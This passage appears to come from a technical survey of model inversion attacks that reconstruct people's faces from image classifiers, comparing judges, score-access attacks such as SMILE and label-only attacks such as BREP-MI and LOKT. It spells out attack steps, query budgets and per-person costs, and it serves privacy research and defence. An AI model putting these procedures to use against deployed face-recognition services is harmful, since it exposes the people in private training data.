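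| Attack | Private data and target network | Standard judge | Gemini | Gemini-rejected images that the standard judge accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPA | FaceScrub, ResNet18 | 91.39% | 28.37% | 90.09% |
| PPA | FaceScrub, MobileNet-V2 | 83.37% | 47.18% | 80.39% |
| IF-GMI | FaceScrub, ResNet18 | 95.85% | 34.46% | 94.60% |
| PPA | Dog breeds, ResNeSt101 | 81.98% | 74.58% | 61.07% |
| PLG-MI | CelebA, VGG16 | 98.73% | 73.73% | 99.49% |
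| LOMMA | CelebA, VGG16 | 90.13% | 79.93% | 90.70% |
| KED-MI | CelebA, VGG16 | 73.13% | 69.53% | 69.80% |
| BREP-MI (label-only) | CelebA, VGG16 | 80.94% | 72.91% | 79.01% |

No attack reached an 80% success rate when judged by Gemini, although several had exceeded 90% under the standard judge. The size of the drop varied widely, partly depending on the auxiliary data, so published results can't all be corrected by the same factor.

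Recounting also changed the rankings. KED-MI, LOMMA and PLG-MI all attacked the same kind of network, trained on the same 1,000 people. Under the standard judge, the attacks appear to improve steadily, with success rates of 73%, 90% and 99%. Under Gemini, LOMMA beats PLG-MI, and the best and worst attacks are only about 10 percentage points apart.

Recounting also changes how effective defences appear. *Model Inversion Robustness* (2024), by several of the same researchers, proposed training only the later layers of a network on the private data. Under the standard judge, this appeared to cut the accuracy of the PPA attack on FaceScrub from 84.69% to 34.17%. With Gemini as the judge, accuracy was 28.68% without the defence and 25.09% with it. Two other defences, which remove some of the network's internal shortcuts, looked worse than this one under the standard judge but better under Gemini.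 Ho and colleagues suggest that the defences mainly stop adversarial patterns from carrying over to the judge. If so, part of the privacy gain reported in earlier studies was only a drop in the number of images that the judge wrongly counted as successes.

### What the label-only figure means

In the label-only test, the attacker used BREP-MI, which moves a latent vector away from the edge of the region where the model returns the target's label. Attack accuracy fell by only eight points, from 80.94% under the standard judge to 72.91% under Gemini. Yet Ho and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 79.01%, which could be misread as meaning that nearly four in five reconstructions failed.

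The 79.01% figure covers only the images that Gemini rejected. All the published figures fit a test of 299 reconstructions, of which Gemini accepted 218 and rejected 81. The standard judge accepted 64 of those 81, or 79.01%. It also rejected 40 of the 218 that Gemini accepted, so its total was 242, only 24 more than Gemini's. The 64 disputed successes were 21% of all the images and 26% of those the standard judge accepted.

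The same arithmetic applies to every row of the table. Let $g$ be the share of images that Gemini accepts, $t$ the share of those that the standard judge also accepts, and $f$ the false-positive rate. Then

$$\text{attack accuracy under the standard judge} = g\,t + (1-g)\,f.$$

In the label-only test, $t$ is 81.65% and $f$ is 79.01%. In the PPA example, they are 94.58% and 90.09%. So the standard judge accepted images at almost the same rate whether or not Gemini had accepted them. A judge that accepted four images in five at random would also have a false-positive rate of about 80%. The two judges hardly agree about individual images, but we can't tell from these rates which one is right.

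### Checking Gemini against people

Ho and colleagues drew 30 reconstructions from each of ten setups and had four people assess each one. They kept the 215 of 300 images on which at least three people agreed. Gemini answered yes for 95.16% of the reconstructions that people had accepted and 22.88% of those they had rejected. The second figure is about five times Gemini's rate of mistaken matches on real photographs.

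In a separate comparison, the false-positive rate measured against human judgement was 15.13% for Gemini and 43.70% for the standard judge. The 15.13% and 22.88% figures come from different sets of images, since the first is consistent with about 119 human-rejected reconstructions and the second with about 153.

Gemini did better than the standard judge on the images the human raters agreed on. But 43.70% is lower than the standard judge's false-positive rate in 22 of the 23 undefended setups when Gemini supplied the reference. Dropping the images that divided the raters may explain part of this difference, because those were the hardest cases. Gemini's 22.88% is based on about 153 images, so sampling error alone gives it a range of roughly 16% to 30%.

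These errors matter most when the score is low. If Gemini answered yes for 95.16% of true likenesses and 22.88% of false ones in the main PPA experiment, its total of 28.37% would imply that people would accept only about 8% of the reconstructions:

$$\frac{28.37 - 22.88}{95.16 - 22.88} \approx 0.076.$$

Substituting 15.13% gives about 17%. The same corrections hardly change the label-only result, giving 69% and 72%. These corrections can't be exact, since Gemini's error rate must differ between setups. In one of the 27 setups, Gemini accepted only 1.56% of all reconstructions, far below the 22.88% that false matches alone would have produced.

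Gemini's answers were otherwise fairly stable. Gemini 2.5 gave 29.08% on the main PPA experiment, and three phrasings of the question averaged 29.19%, with a standard deviation of about three points. Consistency between two versions of one product is limited reassurance, though, because both may make the same errors.

### Judges that disagree in the other direction

The standard judge can also accept fewer reconstructions than human raters do. In *Do Vision-Language Models Leak What They Learn?*, Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2025), an overlapping team, attacked models that answer questions about images, again with full access. They had fine-tuned each model to name the people in FaceScrub or CelebA or, in one case, to name dog breeds. Against one model on FaceScrub, the standard judge accepted 37.62% of reconstructions, Gemini 61.01% and human raters 56.93%. For another, the figures were 13.21%,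 32.03% and 54.48%.

Gemini and the human raters differed by up to 23 points in that study, with Gemini sometimes higher and sometimes lower. The human figures stayed between 53% and 61% across six experiments, while Gemini's ranged from 32% to 78%. People who answered partly at random would produce a similarly narrow range. The multiple-choice test in the 2015 study guarded better against random answers.

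In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (October 2026), Smith, Torp and Breuer tested an alternative to the usual classifier for scoring reconstructions. They trained a second version of that classifier on images altered to mislead it, which pushes it towards features that people can see. They then scored the same reconstructions with both versions.

| Target model under PPA | Standard judge | Adversarially trained judge |
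|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub, undefended | 82.3% | 46.3% |
| CelebA, undefended | 45.9% | 51.8% |
| FaceScrub, target also adversarially trained | 43.0% | 90.1% |

The first row supports Ho and colleagues, who found a drop from 86.84% to 30.26% on the same type of network and the same dataset. Two quite different replacement judges therefore indicate that the standard judge overcounts there, though they differ on how much. In the last row the difference is in the opposite direction, possibly because the standard judge missed a visible likeness. Alternatively, the new judge may be biased towards targets trained the way it was, which would recreate the original problem in another form. Smith and colleagues treat neither judge as the truth, and their measures include no human ratings that could decide between them.

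Some studies measure success without a classifier trained on the private data. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026), which reconstructs faces from embeddings, compares each reconstruction with the real photograph using two separate face recognisers. It counts a success when the similarity between the two images passes a fixed threshold, set where false matches and false rejections are equally common. This suits the impersonation threat that *DiffMI* describes, where the harm is deceiving another recogniser. It tests less directly whether an acquaintance would recognise the face.

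### Reading the scores in later experiments

A high score from the standard judge is still evidence that information has leaked. The judge matched randomly chosen faces to their assigned names less than 1% of the time, so the attack must have drawn something specific to the person from the target model. But the score doesn't show that anyone would recognise the result, or that it resembles a particular training photograph. Torp and colleagues trained a network on FaceScrub images with 97.8% of the pixels deleted, and the standard judge still assigned 59.2% of the reconstructions to the right person. The figure was 63.4% for a network of similar accuracy trained on complete images.

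A low score is also ambiguous, because the attack may have been badly tuned. Smith and colleagues increased attack accuracy against one defended FaceScrub model from 10.5% to 69.2% by changing the loss and raising the step size tenfold, with the standard judge throughout. Accuracy against the undefended model also rose, from 82.3% to 96.9%.

There is little evidence on overcounting for attackers with limited access. Ho and colleagues re-scored one label-only attack, BREP-MI, and no attack that relied on confidence scores. That single result can't show whether limited access makes the standard judge more reliable. BREP-MI's eight-point drop is compatible with the idea that an attacker who can't follow gradients might find fewer hidden patterns, but the drops for the three full-access attacks on the same kind of network in the table were 4, 10 and 25 points.

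## Image experiments in which the attacker sees confidence scores

An attacker with score access can tell whether a change to an image helped. If a slightly narrower nose raises the target person's score from 0.012 to 0.013, the attacker keeps it and tries another change. A gradient would show the effect of every small change at once. Researchers have made up for the missing gradient in three ways: training a network to map the target model's scores back to images, searching by trial and error, and building a copy of the target whose gradients they can compute. Before 2025, each of these took roughly 80,000 queries or more to produce a first face from a deep network. SMILE, published in 2025, needs about 3,500.

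The accuracies below come from versions of the standard judge, which Ho and colleagues have not checked on any attack that uses scores.

### Running the model backwards

In 2019, Yang and colleagues introduced an inversion network that turns a list of scores into an image. The target model in their main face experiments classified 64-by-64-pixel greyscale photographs of 530 people, with 85.7% accuracy on unseen photographs. Such a classifier gives most names scores very close to zero, and the inversion network can easily fail to use the small differences among them. They therefore took the logarithm of each score first, which enlarges these differences. For example, the natural logarithms of 0.001 and 0.00001 differ by 4.6, while the scores themselves differ by less than 0.001.

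The training loss, squared pixel error, limits how sharp the results can be, because the output that minimises it is an average:

$$G^*(s) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,x \mid f(x) = s\,]$$

Here $s$ is a list of scores, $f$ is the target model, and the right-hand side is the mean of all auxiliary images $x$ that receive those scores. Few images share a full list of 530 scores, so the average stays close to each of them. Many more share the same top ten scores, and averaging them removes the features they don't share. That may be why the side view was reconstructed facing forward when the network received only a short list.

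*MIRROR* (An, Tao and colleagues, 2022) tested the network on larger classifiers that take colour photographs of up to 224 by 224 pixels. The network received only the target person's identity, as a list with a 1 for that person and 0 for everyone else. It produced blurry, average-looking faces that the target models mostly failed to classify as the intended person. The paper attributes this to the squared-error loss and the network's limited capacity. But the test withheld the detailed confidence scores that the network was built to use, so it is weak evidence about whether an attacker who has those scores could recover the original photograph.

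### Trial and error with a face generator

MIRROR, An and colleagues' attack, uses StyleGAN, a high-resolution image generator. StyleGAN first converts its random input into a second latent vector, whose entries control features of the face more independently than those of the original input do. The attacker searches over this second vector.

The search is a genetic algorithm. The attacker generates many random faces, queries the target model with each one, and keeps those with the highest scores for the targeted person. Each new generation retains the best face so far and fills the remaining places with children of earlier faces. The attacker picks pairs of parents, favouring high scorers, and takes each entry of the child's latent vector from one parent or the other. If the parents score 0.6 and 0.2, each entry comes from the first with probability 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. The attacker then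 makes small random changes and queries the target model again. The search stops when a face's score passes a chosen threshold or after a set number of rounds.

Without some restraint, a search like this can drift to latent vectors unlike any that StyleGAN normally uses, and the faces fall apart. An and colleagues found that just before the final step that produces the second latent vector, each entry roughly follows a bell curve. After every change, the attacker pulls each entry $p_i$ back to within one standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of its mean $\mu_i$:

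$$p_i \leftarrow \min\big(\max(p_i,\; \mu_i - \sigma_i),\; \mu_i + \sigma_i\big)$$

The attack uses only the score for the wanted person, so a service could hide all the others without affecting it.

An and colleagues also tested an alternative to searching that earlier work had neglected. They generated a pool of random faces and took the one with the highest score for the target person. In most cases, this beat the previous state of the art. When people compared MIRROR's face with the best random one, they preferred MIRROR's 68.5% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Much of the likeness apparently came from having a large pool to choose from, and the search improved it moderately.

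Han, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Black-Box Model Inversion Attacks*, replaced the genetic algorithm with an agent, a network that proposes latent vectors and learns from a reward. In the general form of their attack, RLB-MI, the agent moves step by step from a random latent vector $s$ towards its proposal $a$:

$$s' = \alpha s + (1-\alpha)\,a$$

A larger $\alpha$ gives more varied faces but lower accuracy. In their main experiments, Han and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0 and allowed one step, so the agent jumped straight to its proposal. The reward then simplifies to

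$$R = 4\log p_y + 8\log \max\Big(10^{-7},\; p_y - \max_{i \ne y} p_i\Big),$$

where $p_y$ is the wanted person's score and the $p_i$ are everyone else's. The second term stays at about −129 until the wanted person becomes the model's top answer. After that, it rises as the lead over the runner-up grows. Unlike MIRROR, then, RLB-MI needs at least one score besides the target's.

Training took 40,000 rounds per person. The published procedure scores two images per round, which gives the usual count of 80,000 queries. But when $\alpha$ is 0, the two images are identical, so an attacker who reused the first image's score would need only 40,000 queries.

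Han and colleagues compared RLB-MI with earlier attacks on three networks, each trained to identify 1,000 people from CelebA. The generator's training photographs also came from CelebA but showed other people.

| Attack | Access | VGG16 | ResNet-152 | Face.evoLVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Full | 18.5% | 30.0% | 25.4% |
| KED-MI | Full | 70.3% | 76.5% | 74.1% |
| Yang and colleagues | Scores | 7.5% | 4.1% | 11.1% |
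| MIRROR | Scores | 41.3% | 57.0% | 53.0% |
| RLB-MI | Scores | 65.9% | 80.4% | 79.3% |
| BREP-MI | Label only | 58.1% | 72.9% | 72.1% |

RLB-MI beat KED-MI, then a leading full-access attack, on two of the three networks. Extra access can't hurt an attacker, so KED-MI must have used it poorly, and the later full-access attacks LOMMA and PLG-MI scored higher under the standard judge. Torp and colleagues note that limited-access attacks have outperformed only older, low-resolution attacks with full access, and they expect newer, high-resolution full-access attacks to stay ahead.

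MIRROR did worse than BREP-MI, which uses only predicted labels. The comparison is probably unfair to MIRROR, because Han and colleagues ran most of the attacks with one ordinary generator, and MIRROR's clipping was designed for StyleGAN.

With the same access, accuracy still depended heavily on the search method. On the Face.evoLVe network, three learning algorithms for the agent gave accuracies of 38.0%, 67.7% and 79.3%. More queries didn't always improve accuracy. Against a model that recognized 50 people, it peaked at 25,000 rounds and then fell, which Han and colleagues attributed to overfitting. When they trained the generator on FFHQ, a separate collection of faces, the 79.3% accuracy fell to 43.3%.

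### Copying the target model

An attacker who has trained a surrogate model can run the search on it without querying the target again. In *Targeted Model Inversion* (2024), Jeong, Chung and colleagues sent 100,000 StyleGAN faces to the target and used the returned scores to train two networks. One converts a list of scores into a StyleGAN latent vector, which is the starting point for the search. The other is the surrogate, which they built from StyleGAN's discriminator, a network that had already learned a lot about faces from judging whether images looked real. The attacker adjusts the latent vector by gradient descent until the surrogate's scores match the observed ones.

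This attack aims to recover the particular photograph that produced a list of confidence scores. Against a face classifier, the judge assigned 34.1% of its reconstructions to the right person, compared with 25.7% for RLB-MI, 20.3% for MIRROR and 4.4% for Yang and colleagues' network. With full access to the classifier, MIRROR reached 81.3% and PPA reached 77.8%.

Jeong and colleagues' attack scored 20.7% on coverage, which measures how much of the variety among real images the reconstructions capture, compared with 14.4% for PPA. This suggests that it captured differences between photographs of the same person. However, its structural similarity score was 0.241, barely above the 0.234 for RLB-MI, which is designed to reconstruct a typical face.

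The same pattern appeared with chest X-rays, which the target model classified into seven findings. Coverage was 24%, while no other attack reached 2%, but structural similarity was between 0.07 and 0.08 for every attack tested. The reconstructions were clearly more varied, but these results are not good evidence that they matched individual patients' scans. Hardly anything worked on cars, where Jeong and colleagues' attack reached 6.3% and the better of the two full-access attacks reached 6.7%.

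### SMILE: a rough copy, then a short search

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Head to Tail*, combined a surrogate with trial and error. They also chose harder targets. Earlier low-resolution experiments had mostly attacked models of 50 to 1,000 people, with a generator trained on other people from the same collection. Li and colleagues attacked face classifiers that anyone can download, covering 2,622, 8,631 and 10,575 people, and used StyleGANs trained on different collections. Their attack, SMILE, has four steps:

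1. Generate 2,500 random faces, send each one to the target, and store the full list of scores.
2. Take a face-recognition model trained on other people, and retrain its last two layers to reproduce the target's scores.
3. Run the full-access version of MIRROR on this surrogate to produce a face for the wanted person.
4. Use that face as the starting point for a gradient-free search on the real target, with about 1,000 queries.

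The attacker performs the first two steps once and the last two for each person.

Training a good surrogate is difficult because the target model assigns randomly generated faces to names very unevenly. Li and colleagues sent 20,000 faces from a StyleGAN trained on CelebA to a ResNet50 trained on VGGFace2, a collection of celebrity photographs. The names of 65.9% of the 8,631 people were never the top prediction. If every name had been equally likely, the figure would have been about 10%. Doubling the number of faces hardly helped, since most of the new ones went to names that already had many. With only 2,500 faces, 88% of the names got none, mostly because there were fewer faces than names. Even if every name had been equally likely, 75% would have got none.

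SMILE gets around this partly by using the whole list of scores. A person who never comes top still receives a small score on every face, and the surrogate learns from those. The training loss mainly measures how far the surrogate's scores are from the target's, with a smaller term for getting the top name right. Li and colleagues also trained three versions of the final layers side by side, rewarded them for disagreeing, and averaged their answers. Finally, they gave more weight to faces whose top name was rare:

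$$w_c = \frac{1-\beta}{1-\beta^{\,n_c+1}}, \qquad \beta = 0.9$$

Here, $n_c$ is the number of lists in which person $c$ appears among the ten highest scores. A face gets a weight of 0.53 if its top name appears in only one such list, and a weight close to 0.10 if the name is very common.

The surrogate was still poor after these changes. Against the ResNet50, with the CelebA generator, its accuracy on real photographs of the 8,631 people rose from 2.6% to 8.9%. Before the changes, retraining every layer instead of only the last one cut accuracy to 0.4%, because training on so few examples damaged the representation of faces the model had already learned.

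A rough surrogate seems to be enough, and a more accurate one doesn't reliably help. With a generator trained on FFHQ, a surrogate that correctly identified 20.5% of real photographs led to an attack accuracy of 68.7%, while one with 7.0% accuracy on real photographs led to 74.2%. Accuracy on real photographs may be a poor measure of a surrogate's usefulness to the attacker, or the final search may make up for much of the difference.

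For that search, Li and colleagues let a software package choose the algorithm. It picked an evolution strategy that repeatedly alters the best candidate so far and keeps the new version if it scores higher. They also loosened MIRROR's clipping from 1 to 1.7 standard deviations, because the surrogate's face often had the wrong features and the search had to be able to change it more.

### Queries

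Li and colleagues counted the queries that each score-access attack needs.

| Attack | Once, in advance | Per person | Total for 1 person | Total for 50 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLB-MI | 0 | 80,000 | 80,000 | 4,000,000 |
| MIRROR | 100,000 | 20,000 | 120,000 | 1,100,000 |
| SMILE | 2,500 | 1,000 | 3,500 | 52,500 |

For 50 people, SMILE needs 4.8% as many queries as MIRROR and 1.3% as many as RLB-MI, which matters when a service charges for every call. One passage in *From Head to Tail* gives the search's query limit as 2,500, but the paper's query count and its test of doubling the search from 1,000 to 2,000 steps both suggest the limit is 1,000. The figures for the older attacks also depend on who ran the attacks. Jeong and colleagues report that MIRROR needs 160,000 queries for a single image.

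Jeong and colleagues' method uses 100,000 queries however many people the attacker targets, so it needs fewer queries in total than SMILE for 98 or more people.

### Accuracy compared with full access

Li and colleagues tested six target models with two generators each. The table shows a selection. The SMILE figures all use an InceptionV1 surrogate, although other types sometimes did better.

| Target model and its training data | Generator | PPA (full access) | MIRROR (full access) | SMILE | RLB-MI | MIRROR (scores) |
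|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, VGGFace2 | CelebA | 100.0% | 63.3% | 44.2% | 42.9% | 24.5% |
| ResNet50, VGGFace2 | FFHQ | 98.0% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 63.3% | 44.9% |
| InceptionV1, VGGFace2 | FFHQ | 100.0% | 81.6% | 89.8% | 71.4% | 55.1% |
| VGG16, VGGFace | CelebA | 98.0% | 81.6% | 71.4% | 71.4% | 59.2% |
| SphereFace, CASIA | CelebA | 57.1% | 61.2% | 39.5% | 0.0% | 16.3% |

Li and colleagues attacked only the first 49 people in each dataset, so MIRROR's 24.5% is 12 people and RLB-MI's 42.9% is 21. They ran SMILE three times on the same 49 people, and its 44.2% is 65 successes in 147 attempts. A result of 21 out of 49 is compatible with a true rate from about 30% to 57%, so the first row doesn't show whether SMILE or RLB-MI succeeds more often. Li and colleagues report a margin of plus or minus 2.5 points for SMILE in that row, which reflects variation between runs and not the choice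 of people.

Across the twelve combinations of target and generator, SMILE with this surrogate beat RLB-MI ten times, tied once and lost once. SMILE therefore seems at least as accurate as RLB-MI on these models, while using a small fraction of the queries. The widest gaps were on models trained on CASIA. RLB-MI may have been badly tuned for these, because Li and colleagues ran it with its published settings, which Han and colleagues had chosen for much smaller images and fewer people.

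PPA beat SMILE in every test. On the ResNet50 with the CelebA generator, the judge accepted all 49 of PPA's faces and fewer than half of SMILE's. Switching to the FFHQ generator, which produces more varied faces, raised SMILE's accuracy on the ResNet50 by about 24 points, far more than switching from RLB-MI to SMILE did. On some other targets, the choice of generator made little difference.

Li and colleagues warn that RLB-MI's scores are inflated. Some of its faces were badly distorted, yet the judge model was highly confident in them. They argue that a search with so many queries finds adversarial patterns that also fool the judge model, especially on VGGFace, which has the fewest people. That could explain why RLB-MI scored about as well as SMILE on the VGG16.

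SMILE's scores may be inflated too. Its clipping rules out the worst distortions, but Ho and colleagues found heavy overcounting for PPA, which also searches a high-resolution face generator. Li and colleagues report the distance between each reconstruction and the average of the person's real photographs, measured in the judge's internal features. For the ResNet50 with the CelebA generator, the distances were 151 for PPA, 307 for SMILE, 328 for RLB-MI and 333 for MIRROR with scores. These distances depend on the same judge, so they are not an independent check. Still, SMILE's distance is much closer to those of the other score-access attacks than to PPA's.

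### What SMILE's attacker still needs

SMILE doesn't require the target's weights, its architecture or any private photographs, but the attacker has to know that the target recognises faces. The attacker also needs a face generator and a face-recognition model trained on other people. Both are free to download, and the choice of recognition model may not matter much. When Li and colleagues attacked a VGG16 with surrogates based on CASIA instead of VGGFace2, accuracy fell from an average of 71.3% to between 66.0% and 69.4%. For an unusual kind of medical image, an attacker might have to train both models first.

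The full list of scores may be the hardest requirement to meet. The VGGFace2 models return 8,631 scores per query, whereas many services return only the top few. With a shortened list, SMILE's surrogate would lose the small scores from which it learns about people who never rank first. The final search also needs the target person's score, which a service returning only the top ten would omit until the face was already a fairly good match. The attack is also less accurate when the model's owner has added a defence.

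An and colleagues attacked only people who were absent from the generator's training photographs. Li and colleagues attacked the first 49 people in each dataset and used a generator trained on data from a different collection. But CelebA and VGGFace2 both consist of celebrities, so some of the targets could have been in both.

No 2026 score-access attack on images seems to have replaced SMILE. *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* (October 2026) still uses MIRROR as its example of a score-access attack. The paper reports that converting the weights of palm-image classifiers to 8-bit integers left the full-access attack PLG-MI without a usable gradient. Genetic search doesn't use gradients, so the conversion alone gives no reason to expect protection against an attacker who sees confidence scores.

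*Robust Privacy* (2026) proposes a defence aimed more directly at these attacks. It makes the model's answer the same for all inputs within a small neighbourhood, so the attacker can no longer use small changes to an image to guide a search. This should hamper searches like the last step of SMILE. It might do less against the first step, because the attacker sends 2,500 unrelated faces that are unlikely to fall within the same neighbourhood.

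## Image experiments in which the attacker sees only the predicted label

An attacker who sees only the predicted name can't see whether changing a face raises the target's score, and learns at most one bit from checking whether the changed face keeps the target's name. The two main ways around this are to search for the middle of the region of faces that receive the target's name, and to train a copy of the model on the labels it predicts. Both have reached high accuracy on models that recognize up to 1,000 people. But both need the model to give the target's name to at least one generated face, and when a model covers thousands of people, the attacker often has no such face.

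### Distance in place of confidence

An attacker who could see scores would look for the face $x$ with the largest lead for the target person $c$ over the runner-up:

$$M(x) = f_c(x) - \max_{i \ne c} f_i(x)$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the model's score for person $i$. The attacker learns from the label only whether $M(x)$ is positive. *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion* (Kahla, Chen and colleagues, 2022) replaces the missing score with the distance to the class boundary, where the model's answer changes from the target's name to someone else's.

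For the simplest classifiers, distance and confidence carry the same information. A linear model with two classes, weights $w$ and constant $b$ gives

$$\text{distance} = \frac{w^\top x + b}{\lVert w \rVert}, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^\top x + b)}}.$$

If $w$ has length 1, then inputs at distances 1, 2 and 3 inside the boundary score 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95. Deep networks don't follow such an exact rule. Kahla and colleagues rely on the intuition that a face far from every boundary is more typical of its class than a face near one.

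Their attack, BREP-MI, searches the latent vectors of a face generator:

1. Generate random faces and query each one until the model returns the target's name. Call that face's latent vector $z$.
2. Choose 32 random directions and query the faces at distance $R$ from $z$ in those directions, starting with $R = 2$.
3. If any of the 32 faces lose the name, average their directions and move $z$ the opposite way. Undo the move if the new face itself loses the name.
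4. If all 32 keep the name, save $z$ as the best result so far and enlarge $R$ by 30%.
5. Return to step 2 with new random directions. Stop after 1,000 rounds without a larger sphere and return the saved face.

The move in step 3 is

$$z \leftarrow z - \frac{\alpha}{32} \sum_{n \,:\, \text{name lost}} u_n, \qquad \alpha = \min(R/3,\; 3),$$

where $u_n$ is the $n$-th random direction. Kahla and colleagues proved that for a linear classifier, the average move points ever closer to the true gradient of $M$ as the sphere grows. For a curved boundary, a larger sphere helps only up to a point.

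They tracked the search on a model that classifies 1,000 people from CelebA, and attacked 300 of them. The last column gives the share of reconstructed faces that the standard judge assigned to the right person.

| Radius of the sphere | People for whom the search got this far | Average rounds needed | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 100% | 37 | 23.0% |
| 4.4 | 100% | 157 | 56.0% |
| 7.4 | 100% | 336 | 71.7% |
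| 9.7 | 97% | 503 | 77.7% |
| 12.6 | 71% | 747 | 80.3% |
| 16.3 | 20% | 940 | 70.5% |
| 21.2 | 1.7% | 1,122 | 60.0% |

In the first row, after an average of 37 rounds, the target model assigned the intended label to every face, but the judge did so for fewer than one in four. Accuracy generally rises with distance from the boundary but falls at the largest radii, which Kahla and colleagues attribute to worse estimates of the direction. The evidence for this explanation is weak, because the attack reached radius 16.3 for only 61 people and 21.2 for only five, and these people may differ from the rest.

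*Label-only Model Inversion Attack* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) estimates the missing confidence scores from an image's distance to the decision boundary. The attacker adds random noise of size $\sigma$ to photographs from the target class and counts how often the label changes. If a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies lose the label, the estimated distance is $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve. The estimate is $1.28\sigma$ when 10% of the copies lose the label and $2.33\sigma$ when 1% do. The attacker converts the distance into a confidence score for the target class, divides the remainder equally among the other classes, and trains an inversion network on the resulting lists of scores.

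With ten classes and a recovered score of 0.82, the attack assigns 0.02 to each of the other nine classes. This loses the small differences among scores that Yang and colleagues' inversion network used to recover individual photographs, so Ye and colleagues aim for a representative face. Their attacker also starts with photographs of the target people, such as profile views. Some of the likeness in the front-facing results may therefore come from those photographs, so the results are weaker evidence of a leak than those of BREP-MI, whose auxiliary data show only other people.

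### What BREP-MI achieved and what it cost

Kahla and colleagues attacked 64-by-64-pixel face classifiers trained on 1,000 people from CelebA, 200 from FaceScrub and 50 from PubFig83, a smaller celebrity collection. They trained the generator on images of the remaining people in the same collection. Attack accuracy was 75.7% on CelebA, 35.7% on FaceScrub and 66.0% on PubFig83. KED-MI, with full access to the model, reached 82.0%, 48.0% and 62.0%.

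BREP-MI easily beat Zhang and colleagues' 2019 attack, which had access to the model's weights but scored only 32.0% on CelebA. Kahla and colleagues suggest that the older attack improves one candidate at a time and can settle on a narrow peak of high confidence, whereas BREP-MI requires the model to identify a whole neighbourhood of faces as the target person. This may also be why BREP-MI's score fell only eight points when Ho and colleagues re-scored it with Gemini, since a fragile hidden pattern is less likely to persist throughout a large neighbourhood.

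They estimate that the attack takes 10,000 to 16,000 queries per person. At 32 queries per round, the search needed about that many on average to reach radius 7.4 or 9.7. But the stopping rule requires another 1,000 rounds without progress, which adds at least 32,000 queries. *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer* (Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2023) later counted 17.98 million queries for the CelebA experiment, including the search for starting faces. If that covers one search for each of the 300 people, it is about 60,000 per person.

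Many of these queries seem avoidable. By radius 9.7, the search had produced accepted faces for at least 75% of the 300 people, almost the same as the final result. The attacker can't observe accuracy during a real attack, but could practise on their own model and choose a radius in advance.

### Training a copy on labels

LOKT, an attack by Nguyen and colleagues, builds a surrogate model from the target's labels and then runs a full-access attack on the surrogate. When they built a surrogate the obvious way, by training a classifier on public photographs labeled by the target, and ran KED-MI on it, attack accuracy was only 5.9%. This was partly because the target gave many people's names to very few photographs each. Adding altered copies of the photographs with the rarer names raised accuracy to 9.6%.

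LOKT instead trains the surrogate and a generator together. The generator $G$ receives random numbers and a requested name $y$, and produces a face $x = G(z, y)$. The attacker sends this face to the target model $T$, which returns a name $T(x)$. Early in training, this is almost never the name requested. A classifier $C$ learns the target's answer by minimising

$$-\log C_{T(x)}(x),$$

where $C_k(x)$ is the probability it gives to name $k$. The generator in turn minimises $-\log C_y(x)$, so it learns to make faces that the classifier assigns to the requested name. Both also take part in the usual contest over whether a picture looks real, and this is the only use of the public photographs. As the generator improves, it produces more faces for the rarer names, which gives the classifier better training data. KED-MI reached 42.1% on this classifier.

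Nguyen and colleagues then generated another 500,000 faces, had the target label them, and trained three larger networks on the labeled faces. They attacked all three networks at once using PLG-MI, with LOKT's generator in place of PLG-MI's usual one.

A surrogate trained only on the target's labels can still learn where the target is confident. Nguyen and colleagues explain this by the order in which networks learn. Faces that share the common features of an identity are easy to learn, so the surrogate quickly becomes confident about them, and the target tends to be confident about the same faces. When they checked the target's scores, which the attacker wouldn't have, most generated faces that the surrogate scored above 0.9 also scored highly on the target.

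Nguyen and colleagues report that LOKT used 12.66 million queries in the CelebA experiment, about 30% fewer than BREP-MI's 17.98 million. LOKT makes almost all its queries before attacking anyone, whereas BREP-MI makes about 60,000 per person, so LOKT uses fewer only when the attacker targets more than roughly 210 people. Li and colleagues put the price of commercial face recognition at \$0.001 or more per query. At \$0.001, attacking a single person would cost about \$60 with BREP-MI and \$12,660 with LOKT.

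Other attacks require less from the labels. *Unstoppable Attack* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the target model to label public images, then trains a diffusion model on them. The diffusion model turns random noise into a picture step by step, guided by a requested label. The attacker generates several candidates, alters them at random, and keeps those whose label changes least often. Like BREP-MI, this attack relies on neighbourhoods, but it uses them to choose among generated images rather than to steer a search.

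In *Data-Free Model-Related Attacks* (2025), "label-only model inversion" means picking a random image with the right label from the attacker's own synthetic data. BREP-MI's 23% accuracy near the start of its search suggests that such an image might be a poor likeness. It may show what a disease typically looks like, but it is weak evidence about any person in the training set.

### Do labels nearly match full access?

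Kahla and colleagues describe BREP-MI's results as comparable to those of the best full-access attack, by which they mean KED-MI. Nguyen and colleagues later ran both label-only attacks and two full-access attacks on the same type of network, with the same judge. They say LOKT also performs comparably to full-access attacks.

| Private data | Generator's training data | BREP-MI (labels) | LOKT (labels) | KED-MI (full access) | PLG-MI (full access) |
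|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | CelebA, other people | 73.9% | 93.9% | 81.1% | 99.0% |
| FaceScrub | FaceScrub, other people | 40.2% | 58.6% | 55.2% | 92.5% |
| PubFig83 | PubFig83, other people | 55.6% | 80.0% | 66.0% | 99.6% |
| CelebA | FFHQ | 43.0% | 62.1% | 54.2% | 95.0% |
| FaceScrub | FFHQ | 37.3% | 53.7% | 50.8% | 89.1% |
| PubFig83 | FFHQ | 72.8% | 94.4% | 84.0% | 100.0% |

LOKT beat KED-MI in every row, but PLG-MI is a better comparison because LOKT runs PLG-MI on its surrogate. The difference between the last column and LOKT's is therefore close to a direct measure of what the attacker loses by having only labels, though it isn't exact because the generators also differ. The gap is 5 or 6 points in two rows, 20 in one, and 33 to 35 in the other three. The claim that labels nearly match full access therefore holds for some combinations of data but is far from true for others.

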